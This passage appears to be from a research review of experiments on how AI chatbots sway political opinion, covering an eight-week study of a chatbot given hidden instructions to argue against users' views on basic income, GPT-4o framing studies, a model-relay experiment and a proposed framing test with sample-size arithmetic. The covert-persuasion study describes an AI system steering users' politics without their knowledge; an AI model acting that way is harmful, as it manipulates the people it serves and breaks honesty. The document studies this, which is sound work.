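Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slanted arguments in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone), but only briefly and only when a conversation offered a natural opening.

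Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The table shows each approach's effects relative to control participants. Several rows use standard deviations (SD), which measure a change relative to how much people's answers normally vary.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
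| Shift in attitudes towards basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The covert campaign had little effect. The one-point shift was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: −1.6 to 3.7 points). The shift of 0.034 SD was significant only on a one-sided test, which Velez and colleagues had planned in advance.

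This is partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added an economics news story and conversation starters to the platform, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But this does not explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect on people who received the intended argument was still only 0.068 SD. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

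People in the covert group noticed the bias a little. They trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and used it about as often, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People in the open conversation noticed the bias far more, yet their opinions also changed far more. Together with the writing assistant experiments, this shows that how biased people think a model is poorly predicts how much it influences them. A study that measured only whether readers found an answer slanted could miss a large effect on their opinions.

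The covert arguments against basic income often introduced a competing frame by acknowledging its benefits first, while those in favour usually mentioned no drawbacks. This difference was unplanned. The arguments in favour had the larger effect (0.057 SD, compared with 0.022 SD). Velez and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot raising arguments against basic income less often. Acknowledging the benefits may also have weakened those arguments, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

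A smaller experiment on the same platform more closely resembles uneven emphasis in an ordinary answer. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media either favourably or with a balance of advantages and disadvantages. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and a shift of 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. Both versions addressed the topic participants had come to discuss, so exposure did not depend on the topic coming up. Framing in an answer to a political question similarly reaches everyone who asks it.

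However, the number of people who ask such questions limits the total effect. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On their own platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

Neither the basic income arguments nor the favourable account of social media was a frame in media scholars' sense. The chatbot's instructions specified which side to support but not which aspect of the subject to stress. Velez and colleagues therefore measured the effect of slanted arguments but did not test whether arguments about poverty have a different effect from arguments about automation.

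### The closest tests of framing alone

An experiment that isolates framing would give people model answers that differ in frame but are neutral in stance. A search found no such experiment. Two studies come close, but both also changed other features of the text.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read factually accurate summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote some by default and others from prompts designed to produce a liberal or conservative framing. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

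| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, written without instructions to take a side, moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. This suggests that selection and wording can influence readers even when the facts are accurate. The effect was small, and it was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives analyzed separately.

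The comparison also does not isolate framing, because Wikipedia's text and GPT-4o's could differ in style, detail and how openly they sympathised with the strikers. Shu and colleagues did not hold stance constant. They describe the framing as liberal or conservative, so their results do not show whether a particular emphasis, such as fairness or public order, caused the shift.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeated retelling by a model changed the mix of frames more than the balance between the two sides. They wrote texts with two arguments for a proposal and two against, using one strong frame and one weak frame on each side. A Gemini model passed on the important parts of each text to another copy of itself, and so on for 100 steps. The final texts kept 25% of the key points from the strong frames and 14% from the weak ones, but arguments for and against survived at nearly the same rate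 (19% and 20%).

People then read either an original text or a relayed one. They rated the originals 6.46 out of 7 for balance and the relayed texts 4.46. Readers of relayed texts also considered safety more important. But the two groups' average views on the policy were 4.84 and 4.71, a gap that chance could easily explain.

As in the Klan experiment, the text changed how much importance readers gave to a consideration. But opinions also shifted in that experiment. Strong frames on both sides may have prevented a shift here, as the research on competing frames would predict. The relayed texts had also lost most of their detail, and that loss, rather than the change in frames, may have made them seem less balanced.

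A cleaner experiment could use two minimum wage answers that several people had independently rated as neutral, one mostly about jobs and prices and the other mostly about fairness. The answers would match in length, tone and the space they give each side. Each reader would see one answer, then rate its slant, say which considerations matter most and give their own position. As Cacciatore and colleagues would point out, the experiment could not fully separate framing from the persuasiveness of the arguments, but it would show whether a difference that a stance score misses affects readers.

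The experiment would need many participants. For a standard comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

readers per group = 15.7 / (effect in SD)²

Detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, like that of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, would require about 800 readers per group. If presenting both sides halved the effect to 0.07 SD, the number would rise to about 3,200. A study with a few hundred readers could therefore easily miss a small effect of the frame on opinion.
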